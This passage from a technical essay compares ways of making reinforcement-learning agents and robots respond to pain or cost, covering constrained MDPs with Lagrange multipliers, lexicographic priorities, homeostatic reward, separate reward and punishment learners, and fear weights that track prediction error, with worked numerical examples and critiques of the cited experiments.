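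Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do at every value of λ, using any standard learning method. During use, the update rule for λ switches the agent between those behaviors. They prove that the long-run average of each cost meets its limit with probability 1, provided some policy can keep every average cost strictly below its limit. The average return falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the difference between cost and limit in a single step. In a test that required the agent to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

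The theorem does not provide a finished policy, because whenever the updates stop, the agent is left always picking A or always picking B. Methods that relearn the policy as the multiplier changes also lag behind it. In one run of the patrol example, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 training episodes, but the behavior changed about 8,000 episodes later, and the overspend grew in the meantime.

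A more basic worry is that a limit on average cost allows individual actions to exceed it. In the A/B example, half of the agent's actions have a cost of 10, twice the ceiling. That may be fine for battery use, which adds up and which the robot can make good overnight, but it doesn't protect against a burn that ruins a sensor the first time. A ceiling of 5 on every action would rule out A altogether, and the pain limit of 3 for the robot with two corridors worked this way. A designer who asks for "a limit on pain" has to decide whether it applies to the average or to each action.

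An intermediate option is a total budget that the agent must not overdraw. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the state records how much of the budget is left, and the reward becomes minus infinity once it runs out. The 2026 method also keeps a running record in the state, but its penalties are bounded. The penalty at each step is the change in a smooth function of the record, so the penalties along a path add up to the difference between the function's values at the start and the end. This allows proofs of bounds on both the lost reward and the total violation. Because the penalties are bounded, however, the agent can again accept a violation in exchange for enough reward.

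Other recent work aims to produce a policy that an engineer can freeze and test. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a regularisation term of strength ω to the Lagrangian, then alternates small improvements to the policy with small adjustments to the multiplier. If the term is ωλ²/2, a common choice, the A/B example settles at λ = 1 with an average cost of 5 + ω. This removes the tie but overshoots the ceiling by ω, which the designer can make as small as they like. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the other well-known method, adding a penalty on the squared distance from the ceiling. With λ = 1, the fair coin then scores 5 and every other mixture scores less.

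### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that setting a limit on a cost lets designers specify the result they want, in the cost's own units. A fixed penalty weight is much simpler, but it only sets how the agent trades the cost against its goal, and designers find out what level of cost this produces only after training.

In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a multiplier that adjusted itself, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same range of values did. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent with the multiplier, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a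 finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another test, which required removing half of a network's connections, the search for a weight took seven runs.

Sometimes no weighting of pain and effort leads an agent to the desired choice. Of the three routes discussed earlier, the first has a pain of 10 and no effort, the second has no pain and an effort of 10, and the third has 6 of each. An agent that minimizes a weighted sum of pain and effort will never choose the third, whatever positive weights it uses. If it instead minimizes effort with a limit of 6 on the pain of each trip, it will choose the third, because the limit excludes the first route and the third takes less effort than the second.

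The other argument for limits is accountability, which may matter more than the mathematics when the harm is to bystanders. Raising a robot's permitted contact force from 100 newtons to 140 visibly changes what it may do to people, and anyone can check whether the robot stays within the limit, whereas an engineer who lowers the weight given to pain from 1 to 0.8 can call it tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. They concede that a hard limit can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies. For example, a pain of 3.1 is rarely much worse than a pain of 2.9, but a limit of 3 permits only the latter. They also point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use. A robot that stays under its heat limit in a cool laboratory, for instance, may exceed it in hot weather.

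### Safety first

The designer has to set the ceiling at some number and may not know a sensible one. If every route through a building has a pain of at least 4, a robot with a ceiling of 3 can't make any deliveries. If a painless route exists, the same ceiling still lets the robot accept a pain of 3 to save a little effort.

Lexicographic methods replace the number with a ranking of concerns. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent a separate reward for each concern and a separate estimate of each action's value under that reward. The agent finds the best value for the top-ranked reward and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance. It then repeats the process with the second reward among the remaining actions. If avoiding pain comes first, the robot takes the cool corridor when it is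 open. When only the hot one is open, the robot waits, whatever the parcel is worth. This reverses the tie-breaking rule described earlier, which ranked the goal first and accepted any amount of pain.

Vamplew and colleagues claim that no single number can represent a strict priority. This holds if, for example, pain can take any value between 0 and 1 and any reduction in pain outranks a delivery. At each level of pain, delivering the parcel must score higher than not delivering it, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because both outcomes at a lower level of pain must score higher than both at a higher level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of pain would have its own fraction. But there are more levels of pain than fractions, so no single score can represent this priority.

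An engineer can often get round this by giving pain a large enough weight. If any two different pain readings are at least 0.1 apart and no delivery is worth more than 10, a weight above 100 per unit of pain leads to the same choices as a strict priority on avoiding pain, as long as the outcomes are certain. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

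They also show that a strict priority departs less from the axioms behind the reward hypothesis than a ceiling does. A strict priority gives up continuity but keeps independence, while a ceiling on average cost gives up both, as the A/B example shows. Under independence, a mixture can never be better than both of its ingredients, yet the fair coin beats both always picking A, which is forbidden, and always picking B, which earns nothing. Because strict priorities keep independence, an agent that uses them never needs to randomise, and one policy is best from every starting state. Under a ceiling, the best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start.

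The ranking's weakness is that it ignores how much plans differ in risk and value. In Shakerinava and colleagues' formal version, any probability of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. If all plans carry some risk, the agent takes the least risky and considers the goal only to break ties. Given a choice between a delivery worth 1,000 with a risk of 1.000 in a million and no delivery with a risk of 0.999 in a million, it chooses no delivery. Outside a simulation, two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the goal might never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranked objectives suit only cases in which no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

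Skalse and colleagues' experiments include something close to this failure. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push displaced the agent on one step in ten, the safest of their lexicographic agents earned no reward. Ranking the objectives does not always have this result, since two other lexicographic agents were about as safe as the better of the constrained methods and earned more than any of them. The opposite problem arose at a simulated road junction, where every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, and the lexicographic agents went on to improve their second objective, reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which is a questionable description when the agent is a car. With a ceiling on collisions, the multiplier would have kept growing, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating that growth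 as a sign that the requirement cannot be met.

The tolerance is meant to restore some proportion, but it is hard to set. Skalse and colleagues' proof that their agent learns the right ranking assumes a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, which the designer usually cannot know. A larger tolerance can reduce the top-ranked reward by up to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss can reach 1 point.

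A tolerance can also make choices depend on irrelevant options. Suppose the tolerance is 1, and three routes with pains of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 deliver parcels worth 1, 2 and 3. The robot discards the third route, because its pain is more than 1 above the lowest, and takes the second. If the first route, which the robot was not going to use, is then closed, the lowest available pain becomes 0.8. The third route now falls within the tolerance, and the robot takes it.

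In a related design, the agent pursues its top-ranked objective only up to a threshold, then turns to the next one. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods of this kind were rules of thumb without guarantees, and that some agents never reached their goal. They propose fixes for many of these cases. The design also requires someone to choose a number for the threshold, which ranking the objectives was meant to avoid.

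### A ceiling on felt pain

One answer to the question of where the number should come from is the physics of the body. This is the approach Maass takes with the simulated floor layers. Once a year, each worker divides the working time among eight kinds of job by solving a small constrained problem:

maximise the sum of (share of time × expected output)

subject to the sum of (share of time × expected felt pain) ≤ τ

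The worker must also produce at least half of a healthy worker's output to stay in the trade. To get the ceiling τ of 0.38, Maass multiplies the strain on a fresh knee at the normal mix of jobs by 4.4/3.0. Peak pressure in an intact knee is 3.0 megapascals, and repeated loading starts to damage cartilage at 4.4 megapascals.

Maass grants that a weight on pain could carry the same information, but someone would have to choose that weight, and it may have to be exact. A range of weights leads to the right decision when the choice is all or nothing, but only one does when the agent can divide its time in any proportion. The ceiling also requires judgement, since the 4.4 figure comes from a model and Maass calls it a soft anchor.

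A fixed ceiling on average pain limits kneeling more as a worker's knee wears, because the same job hurts more. Suppose kneeling work has an output of 100 and a felt pain of 0.6, while gentler work has an output of 75 and a felt pain of 0.2. Under a ceiling of 0.38, the worker can kneel for 45 per cent of the time. Once wear has raised both pains by half, to 0.9 and 0.3, the worker can kneel for only 13 per cent of the time. The worker therefore shifts to gentler jobs even without knowing how much cartilage is left.

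### Why the limit needs a memory

Strain is an awkward basis for a ceiling because a worker feels it only while doing the work that causes it. Maass's workers assume that a job they have never done is painless. When the ceiling starts to limit them, they move to the best-paid job they have not tried, even if it is nearly as hard on the knee. In the simulation, they leave kneeling, with a load of 90, for carpet laying, with a load of 75. They get closer to the gentle jobs with each job they try and remember.

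Without memory, the process never starts. A worker has to plan the work before feeling it, so one who remembers nothing expects no pain from any job, and the ceiling never limits the plan. Maass ran this case on 1,000 bodies, and the pain signal added nothing to their careers. A worker who remembers only the latest period, like the forgetful floor layers described earlier, does slightly better.

The medical parallel is Charcot arthropathy, the destruction of a joint that has lost sensation, which can happen in the feet of people with diabetes. Patients keep loading an injured joint that someone with normal sensation would protect. In an early version of Maass's model, workers who felt nothing stopped loading the knee as soon as they could no longer kneel properly. Charcot patients do the opposite, so Maass changed the rule to let the workers keep trying. The match between the model and these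 patients on this point is therefore not independent evidence.

The full comparison adds career output, and a worker who is careful from the start, to the careers of the 2,000 simulated floor layers described earlier:

| Worker | Age at which the trade ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels strain, remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
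| Feels strain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Feels nothing, spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Compared with the first row, feeling and remembering lengthened the working life of 69.3 per cent of the bodies and shortened none. The rest would have reached the retirement age of 65 anyway, so the average gain was 4.4 years across all bodies but 6.3 years among those at risk of stopping earlier. Output rose for 76.9 per cent of the bodies and fell for 23.1 per cent. The second row's result is the least stable, varying between 55.7 and 56.2 depending on how the program breaks ties, but memory accounts for most of the gain in either case.

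The last row is the most interesting for a designer. Workers who spared their knees from the start lasted almost two years longer than those who felt and remembered, though they produced less. Maass does not accept them as a fair baseline, because they already know which work is gentle and a newcomer does not. That is reasonable for a person entering a trade. But a manufacturer can wear out a few hundred robots on a test bench and install what it learns. When Maass fitted simple schedules to a separate group of simulated workers, the best of them lasted to 61.6, and another reached an output of 37.0, both better than the pain signal managed. Even giving workers a realistic idea of what untried jobs cost reduced the share of the gain that came from memory from 76 to 60 per cent. (How much an agent should fear what it has not tried is one of the arguments for a changing weight.)

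### When the signal is worth having

Maass proves, in a simplified model, that a pain signal is useful only if individual threats are unpredictable, take little to avoid, and do serious damage if ignored. The fleet of machines with hidden defects met all three conditions, and the signal sharply reduced its losses. A simulated planetary rover did not meet the first, because its wear followed directly from its load. It gained 195.8 months of service with the signal, but 181.2 of those months came simply from working cautiously.

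The care robot lifts patients until its safety certificate lapses. It lasted 51.5 months when it ignored strain, 167.5 when it was always cautious, and 323.3 when it used the current signal alone. Adding a memory reduced this to 289.2 months. The robot could already work out the strain of every activity, so the memory only pushed it towards gentler work than it needed.

All of these results come from simulations, and some depend heavily on how Maass set them up. Maass chose the severity of the knee wear by comparing three versions with a register of disability pensions among Swedish construction workers. The chosen version was the only one within a factor of four of the register on both the overall rate and the share of early exits. The experiments also did not compare the limit with a well-chosen penalty on strain in the same bodies. The results are evidence that feeling and remembering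 strain can protect a body, but much weaker evidence that a limit protects it better than a penalty would.

The result most damaging to the case for a felt limit came when Maass added a work rule that capped the time every worker could spend kneeling, including those who felt nothing. With the cap in place, the pain signal shortened careers by about a year on average, and 43.6 per cent of the bodies lost working time because of it. Maass sets this version aside because the cap matches what real floor layers do, which may already reflect their pain. A cap on exposure is easy to install in a robot, though, and Maass concludes that a worker with such a cap does not need the felt signal.

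## The case for a weight that changes

A fixed ceiling on strain already changes how much an agent will give up to avoid pain, because the multiplier rises and falls with the work available. The third position makes such changes a deliberate part of the design, with a rule that raises or lowers the influence of an aversive signal as circumstances change. The hard part is deciding which circumstances should count. Some rules depend on the condition of the body, and others on how badly the agent has been predicting what happens to it.

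### Prices that follow the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived an animal's rewards from the state of its body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point h*. The animal's drive D is its distance from all the set points taken together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

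The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m are constants, with n > m > 1. If n is 4, m is 2 and the body regulates only one quantity, the drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose a robot's casing has a set point of 30 degrees, and a trip through the hot corridor warms it by 2 degrees.

| Casing before | Casing after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
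|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 28 | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| 30 | 32 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 33 | 35 | 9 | 25 | −16 |

Homeostatic reward favors 2 degrees of warming when a robot is cold, penalizes it slightly when the robot is at its set point, and penalizes it heavily when the robot is already hot. The reward function itself never changes, so a defender of fixed weights can claim it as an example of including the situation in the state. It also doesn't expose the robot to the trading cycle, provided the robot can read its own temperature.

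The exponents also make the robot risk-averse, which a fixed weight does not. With a squared drive, a robot at its set point loses 1 from a guaranteed deviation of 1 degree, but an average of 4 (16 ÷ 4) from a one-in-four chance of a 4-degree deviation. Keramati and Gutkin regard this as sensible for a body, since rare large deviations can kill.

A less attractive consequence is that one need weakens the response to another. If the robot's battery is 6 units below its set point, the trip in the last row brings a reward of about −6.7 instead of −16, because the battery already accounts for most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with this property to match animal behavior. Hunger inhibits sexual behavior, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But a low battery does not make a hot casing safer, so a robot using this formula might do too little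 to avoid overheating when it is short of power.

Discounting matters more here than in the earlier examples. Suppose the robot overheats by 5 degrees on one step and cools back to its set point on the next. Without discounting, it receives −25 and then +25, which is the same total as if it had never overheated. In general, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Whenever γ is below 1, maximising this total means minimising the discounted deviations, as Keramati and Gutkin prove. They conclude that an animal has to discount the future if seeking reward is to keep its body stable. However, the formula also multiplies every passing deviation by 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.9 the brief overheating costs 2.5, and at 0.99 it costs only 0.25. A far-sighted robot would accept it for almost any parcel, which is reasonable only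 if the heat does no lasting harm.

Keramati and Gutkin's agents can also learn to act before the body is disturbed. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A robot could cool its casing by 1 degree before entering the hot corridor. It would be 1 degree too cold before the corridor and 1 degree too hot after it, so the squared deviations would add up to 2 instead of 4.

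An animal that learns from deviations cannot learn that a state is fatal by visiting it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point, knew nothing, and moved one unit up or down at a time. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 moves. A long run of wrong moves is unlikely even without learning, and each wrong move brings an immediate punishment that makes the next less likely. This protection depends on small, reversible steps, so it would not help a robot whose first touch of a hot pipe destroys a sensor.

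Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), combines homeostatic reward with neural networks. Homeostatic reward determines how the penalty for heat varies with temperature, but not the overall size of that penalty. If a robot also has a goal outside its body, such as delivering parcels, the designer still has to choose how many points of goal value one unit of drive is worth.

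### Learning the worst case separately

A homeostatic agent still learns from one number. Other designs split the reward R into two parts and give each part its own learner. An early example is MaxPain, from Elfwing and Seymour's *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017). The goal learner receives r⁺, which equals R when R is positive and 0 otherwise. The pain learner receives r⁻, which equals R when R is negative and 0 otherwise. Each keeps an estimate Q of what follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

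Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α × [r⁺ + γ × max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)]

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α × [r⁻ + γ × min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate. The goal learner is updated as if the agent will take the best action next, and the pain learner as if it will take the worst.

A room with two exits, one leading to a burn of −4 and the other to nothing, shows what the second assumption adds. A learner that expects the robot to choose well predicts no pain from entering the room. The pain learner, with a discount factor of 0.9, predicts −3.6. Its estimates therefore make the robot cautious near every hazard, which is useful if the robot sometimes slips or tries actions at random. But they are poor predictions of the pain the robot will actually experience. If the robot could bump into a wall on every step and lose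 0.1 each time, the pain learner would predict a discounted total of −1, even if the robot never hit a wall.

The agent then has to combine the two learners. One way is to mix their preferred policies:

chance of an action = w × (its chance under the goal policy) + (1 − w) × (its chance under the pain-avoiding policy)

A fixed weight w sets how often the robot follows each policy, regardless of how much the goal is worth. Suppose the goal policy always takes the hot corridor and the pain-avoiding policy never does. With w at 0.5, the robot goes through the heat on half its trips, whether the parcel is worth 10 or 1,000. Because half the trips still end in a burn, the fixed weight also protects the robot less than a limit on each trip would.

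Separate learners seem to help most when the environment changes. In changing grid worlds, agents with one max learner and one min learner have outperformed agents with a single learner. The paired learners can raise some estimates and lower others without one update undoing the other, and a signal resembling mood can shift the balance between them when conditions change. Simulated agents with a separate learner for each bodily need also reached a balanced state sooner and kept it better after a change.

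MaxPain's learners do not influence each other's estimates, and the policies meet only when the agent acts. Its successor softDMP, the subject of *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024), replaced the hard max and min with softer averages and stored experiences for the two learners separately. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let each policy shape the other. Let g be the goal policy and c the cautious one:

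g(a) ∝ c(a) × exp(η × Q⁺(a))

c(a) ∝ g(a) × exp(η × Q⁻(a))

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that the chances add up to 1. Since Q⁻ is never above zero, the cautious policy avoids actions with a bad worst case. A small η lets each policy pull strongly on the other. The same coupling enters the learning targets, which replace the bracketed sums in MaxPain's updates:

target⁺ = r⁺ + (γ ÷ η) × log Σ c(a′) exp(η × Q⁺(s′, a′))

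target⁻ = r⁻ − (γ ÷ η) × log Σ g(a′) exp(−η × Q⁻(s′, a′))

Each sum covers the actions available in the next state. Suppose η is 1, the goal learner values the hot corridor 1 point above the cool one, and the cautious policy gives the hot corridor a 10 per cent chance. The goal policy then picks the hot corridor 23 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if the cautious policy gave both corridors equal chances. An advantage of 2.2 points would make the two corridors equally likely, and a larger one would make the hot corridor more likely. The coupling therefore sets how large an advantage the hot corridor must have before the goal policy favours it, and the agent learns that amount.

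Wang and Uchibe tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal of a maze and lost 0.5 for each collision. Across three mazes, with five runs of each method, a standard single-reward learner called DQN took the longest paths and had the most collisions. SoftDMP reduced collisions quickly early in training, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The coupled method learned a little more slowly at first, but its paths were then competitive in length and its collision rate was steadier.

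In a grid world, the policies became overconfident early in training, which kept knowledge of punishments from spreading, and the agent took risky shortcuts. To counter this, Wang and Uchibe blended each policy with a uniform one before the other learner used it. For the robot, they tested several values on these tasks and chose a blend of 60 per cent uniform and an η of 1,000, whereas the rival methods used the best settings from earlier studies. With those settings and four possible actions, the cautious policy can offset a difference of only about 0.0013 points in any one choice. Small effects can add up as estimates spread, but it is hard to tell how much of the steadier behavior comes from the coupling.

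### A fear that follows surprise

None of these methods has a firm rule for when pain should count for more. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It addresses the risk that an agent that is still learning may explore too boldly and be too badly damaged to benefit from any later gains.

Their agent has an instrumental system, which learns the value of actions from rewards and pains together, and a Pavlovian fear system, which learns only where pain occurs. The instrumental system works out a prediction error δ after each step and uses it to correct its estimate:

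δ = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The fear system takes only the punishment p, which is the size of R when R is negative and 0 otherwise, and learns how much pain to expect from each state:

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + α × [p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s)]

In every state, some actions count as withdrawal. The expected pain raises the score of those actions and of no others:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × Vₚ(s)

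score of any other action = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The agent picks actions partly at random, favouring those with higher scores. If the instrumental values of going forward and withdrawing are 6 and 1, and the expected pain is 4, then going forward scores 3 and withdrawing scores 2.5 when ω is 0.5, so the agent is more likely to go forward. When ω is 0.6, the scores are 2.4 and 2.8, and the agent is more likely to withdraw. Each unit of expected pain offsets ω ÷ (1 − ω) units of instrumental value, which is 0.11 when ω is 0.1, 1 when it is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.9.

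The new part is the rule for ω. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors, ignoring their sign, and sets ω in proportion to it:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω × α) × Ω + α_Ω × α × |δ|

ω = min(κ × Ω, 1)

The constant α_Ω controls how fast the average moves, and κ converts that average into a weight. An agent becomes fearful when it is often surprised and relies more on its instrumental estimates once it has learned what to expect.

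Mahajan and colleagues tested the rule in a grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each painful square. One move in ten went sideways from the chosen direction. The agents made 1,000 attempts to reach the goal, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

| Weight on fear | Total pain | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | Lower than with no fear system | Fewer than at 0.5 |
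| Fixed at 0.5 | Lowest of the fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | Poor | Poor |
| Flexible | Almost as low as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

With a weight of 0.9, the agent did badly on both counts because it lost track of the goal and wandered, and each attempt ended only when the agent got there. The formula may be partly responsible, because multiplying every instrumental value by 0.1 shrinks the differences between actions, which makes the agent's choices more random as well as more fearful.

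The flexible weight fell as the agent learned but settled at 0.42 rather than zero, because some moves always didn't go as intended and so the prediction errors never disappeared. When the researchers moved the goal to another corner halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 stuck more rigidly to its old behavior.

Another task, a T-shaped maze, shows how a constant fear affects learning. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but the path to the right arm crossed squares with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. An agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. With larger fixed weights on fear, the agent seldom went to the right arm and so learned less about its reward. Mahajan and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a large reward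 cannot erase the memory of pain. But the right arm was the better option by the agent's own figures, so avoiding it makes sense only if those figures understate the harm.

The other task offered three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed weight made the agent safer up to 0.7. Above that, the agent could experience more pain and take more steps, because it kept to the pain-free squares, took longer to find the goal and was exposed to more sideways slips. The safest fixed weight was higher than 0.5, the safest of the three values in the first grid, so a designer who reused 0.5 would have made the agent less safe than it could have been.

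### Jellyfish and electric shocks

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues gave volunteers a virtual-reality task, using a headset, and analysed data from 28 of them. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. The participant either reached out to touch it or pulled their hand back, and then received either a painful electric shock or nothing. Each shock was set to 80 per cent of the highest intensity the participant had agreed to tolerate.

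Touching one colour avoided a shock 80 per cent of the time, and withdrawing from it led to a shock 80 per cent of the time. For a second colour, these odds were reversed. During the first half of the experiment, the chance of a shock for the other two colours was 50 per cent whatever the participant did. In the second half, they followed the same rules as the first two. If fear depends on uncertainty, people should have withdrawn too readily at first and less readily later.

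The participants learned, though far from perfectly. They received 88.96 shocks on average, while someone guessing would have received about 120 and someone who knew every rule from the start about 66.

The direct tests did not support the prediction. The excess of withdrawals in the first half just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and there was no sign that it shrank later (p = 0.7611). Reaction times gave no significant result either. Mahajan and colleagues argue that these measures are too noisy because they cannot distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones, so they compared models of the learning process instead. The score in the table estimates how well each model predicts data it was not fitted to, and lower is better.

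| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8201.53 | 12539.14 |
| Plus a constant leaning towards one action | 7960.00 | 12303.00 |
| Plus a fixed fear weight | 7947.84 | 12296.38 |
| With a flexible fear weight instead | 7863.79 | 12205.52 |

A fixed fear weight improved the prediction of choices by about 12 points, and making the weight flexible added another 84. A constant leaning, which for most people was towards touching the jellyfish, improved prediction much more, by about 242 points. The flexible model therefore has support, but from a fitted curve rather than a change visible in the behavior itself.

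Uncertainty only decreased during the session, so anything else that fades with time, such as the novelty of the shocks, could produce a falling weight. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include colours that become less predictable. Because the task offered no reward apart from avoiding shocks, it cannot show how people weigh pain against a goal.

*Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* describes an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they associated with shocks. The avoidance weakened over time but was still strong after 324 trials without a shock. If human fear does track uncertainty, it seems to fall much more slowly than the evidence of safety accumulates.

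### Tuning the rule instead of the price

The simulations show that a flexible weight can beat three widely spaced fixed weights, but not that it can beat the best fixed weight. The first grid had no agent with a fixed weight of 0.3, or of 0.42, where the flexible weight ended up. The flexible weight, by contrast, was carefully tuned. Mahajan and colleagues tried many combinations of α_Ω and κ for each environment and kept those with the best balance of pain and steps.

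In a review published with the article by Mahajan and colleagues, a referee for the journal eLife raised the related objection that an ordinary learner with a larger penalty for pain might have done just as well without a fear system. The researchers had not run that comparison, and they conceded that an instrumental system alone might produce similar behavior. They replied that fear has known circuits in the brain, whereas nobody has reliably located a multiplier on punishment. That is a good reason to study the model as a theory of people and animals, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to prefer the model, because they can add a multiplier in one line of code.

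The designer also still has to tune the rule, which replaces one number with two. The results held for a range of values near the chosen ones, but κ has to suit the scale of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward and penalty, the prediction errors double as well, and a weight of 0.42 becomes 0.84. The rate at which expected pain trades against instrumental value then rises from 0.72 to more than 5. The same doubling makes no difference to an agent that maximises a single reward. Mahajan and colleagues claim only that some pair of constants eases the trade-off in each environment they tried. Such tuning is common in the field. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), for example, also searched for the best settings of its pain models separately in each environment.

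A flexible weight is easier to justify when the best weight changes after the robot has left the factory, as when the goal moved to another corner. No fixed weight can suit both the early attempts, when the agent knows nothing, and the later ones, when it knows the grid well. Even so, a fixed weight can produce caution that fades if the agent's forecast accounts for what it does not know. Suppose a robot with a fixed weight of 1 thinks an unfamiliar corridor has a 90 per cent chance of a pain of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of a pain of 44. The expected pain is 8, and an effort of 2 brings the total to 10, so the robot refuses a parcel worth 9. If it later learns that the pain is always 4, the total falls to 6 and it accepts.

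That calculation needs a realistic belief about dangers the robot has never met, and a new robot may not have one. A running average of errors needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The rule is probably best understood as a simple substitute for good forecasts of damage, so its value depends on how well surprise predicts danger.

### When surprise is a poor guide to danger

The two often differ, beginning with the start of the simulations, where Mahajan and colleagues set Ω to 0 because they had no principled way to choose another value. The expected pain also starts at 0, so the agent has no learned fear on its first step, when it knows least. It knows which way to withdraw only because the researchers had already trained it in the same grid with punishments alone. Another referee pointed out that this training would expose the agent to a great deal of danger. Mahajan and colleagues answer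 that evolution could have prepared animals in this way. A manufacturer could train robots on a test bench, provided the hazards there resemble those outside.

Unexpected rewards also count as surprise. In the main simulation, α_Ω was 0.6, the learning rate was 0.1 and κ was 6.5. An agent with no record of errors that unexpectedly receives a reward of 1 therefore raises Ω to 0.06 and ω to 0.39. A robot whose parcels vary widely in value would be surprised repeatedly, and it would give more weight to a mild, familiar heat even though the heat had not changed.

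Rare dangers cause the opposite problem. With the same constants, fifty uneventful steps remove more than 95 per cent of the rise in Ω that follows an accident. The expected pain lasts longer, and no reward can overwrite it, but each harmless visit removes a tenth of the estimate if the next state is safe. After twenty such visits, only about 12 per cent remains. If a pipe burst once in 10,000 trips, the robot would therefore nearly always be unafraid when it happened.

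A danger can also be perfectly predictable. If a furnace burns the robot every time and nothing else in the building is random, the errors shrink towards zero, and so does the fear weight. Then only the pain recorded in the instrumental system protects the robot, and the designer has fixed how much that pain counts. If it counts too little, the robot will keep walking into the furnace, and experience will not correct this because the robot predicts each burn accurately.

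Withdrawal cannot always prevent unpredictable pain. In the first half of the jellyfish experiment, two of the colours brought shocks at random, so pulling back achieved nothing, yet the rule gives fear a high weight in those conditions. Mahajan and colleagues mention evidence that fear's influence may depend more on control over the outcome than on its predictability. A robot would then need to measure how much its own actions change the chance of damage, which takes more than a running average.

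The remaining weakness, which motivates limits, is that a large enough reward can still outweigh pain. At an ω of 0.5, an expected pain of 4 does not keep the robot from an action that the instrumental system values at 60. It still does not at 0.9, where going forward scores 6 and withdrawing scores 3.7 if the instrumental system values withdrawing at 1. The goal stops counting only when ω is exactly 1, and then it is ignored for small pains as well as large ones. The referee who asked for the simpler comparison also objected that a large enough reward would lead such an agent to its death, and suggested discarding any plan whose pain exceeds a fixed threshold.

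*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) offers a different solution. The thesis accepts that this kind of fear leads to suboptimal choices and proposes a mechanism by which the brain's dopamine system could combine several learned values optimally. An agent built on that principle could change its priorities without relearning its values, but someone would still have to decide what the priorities should be.

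## Is pain a command or an estimate of badness?

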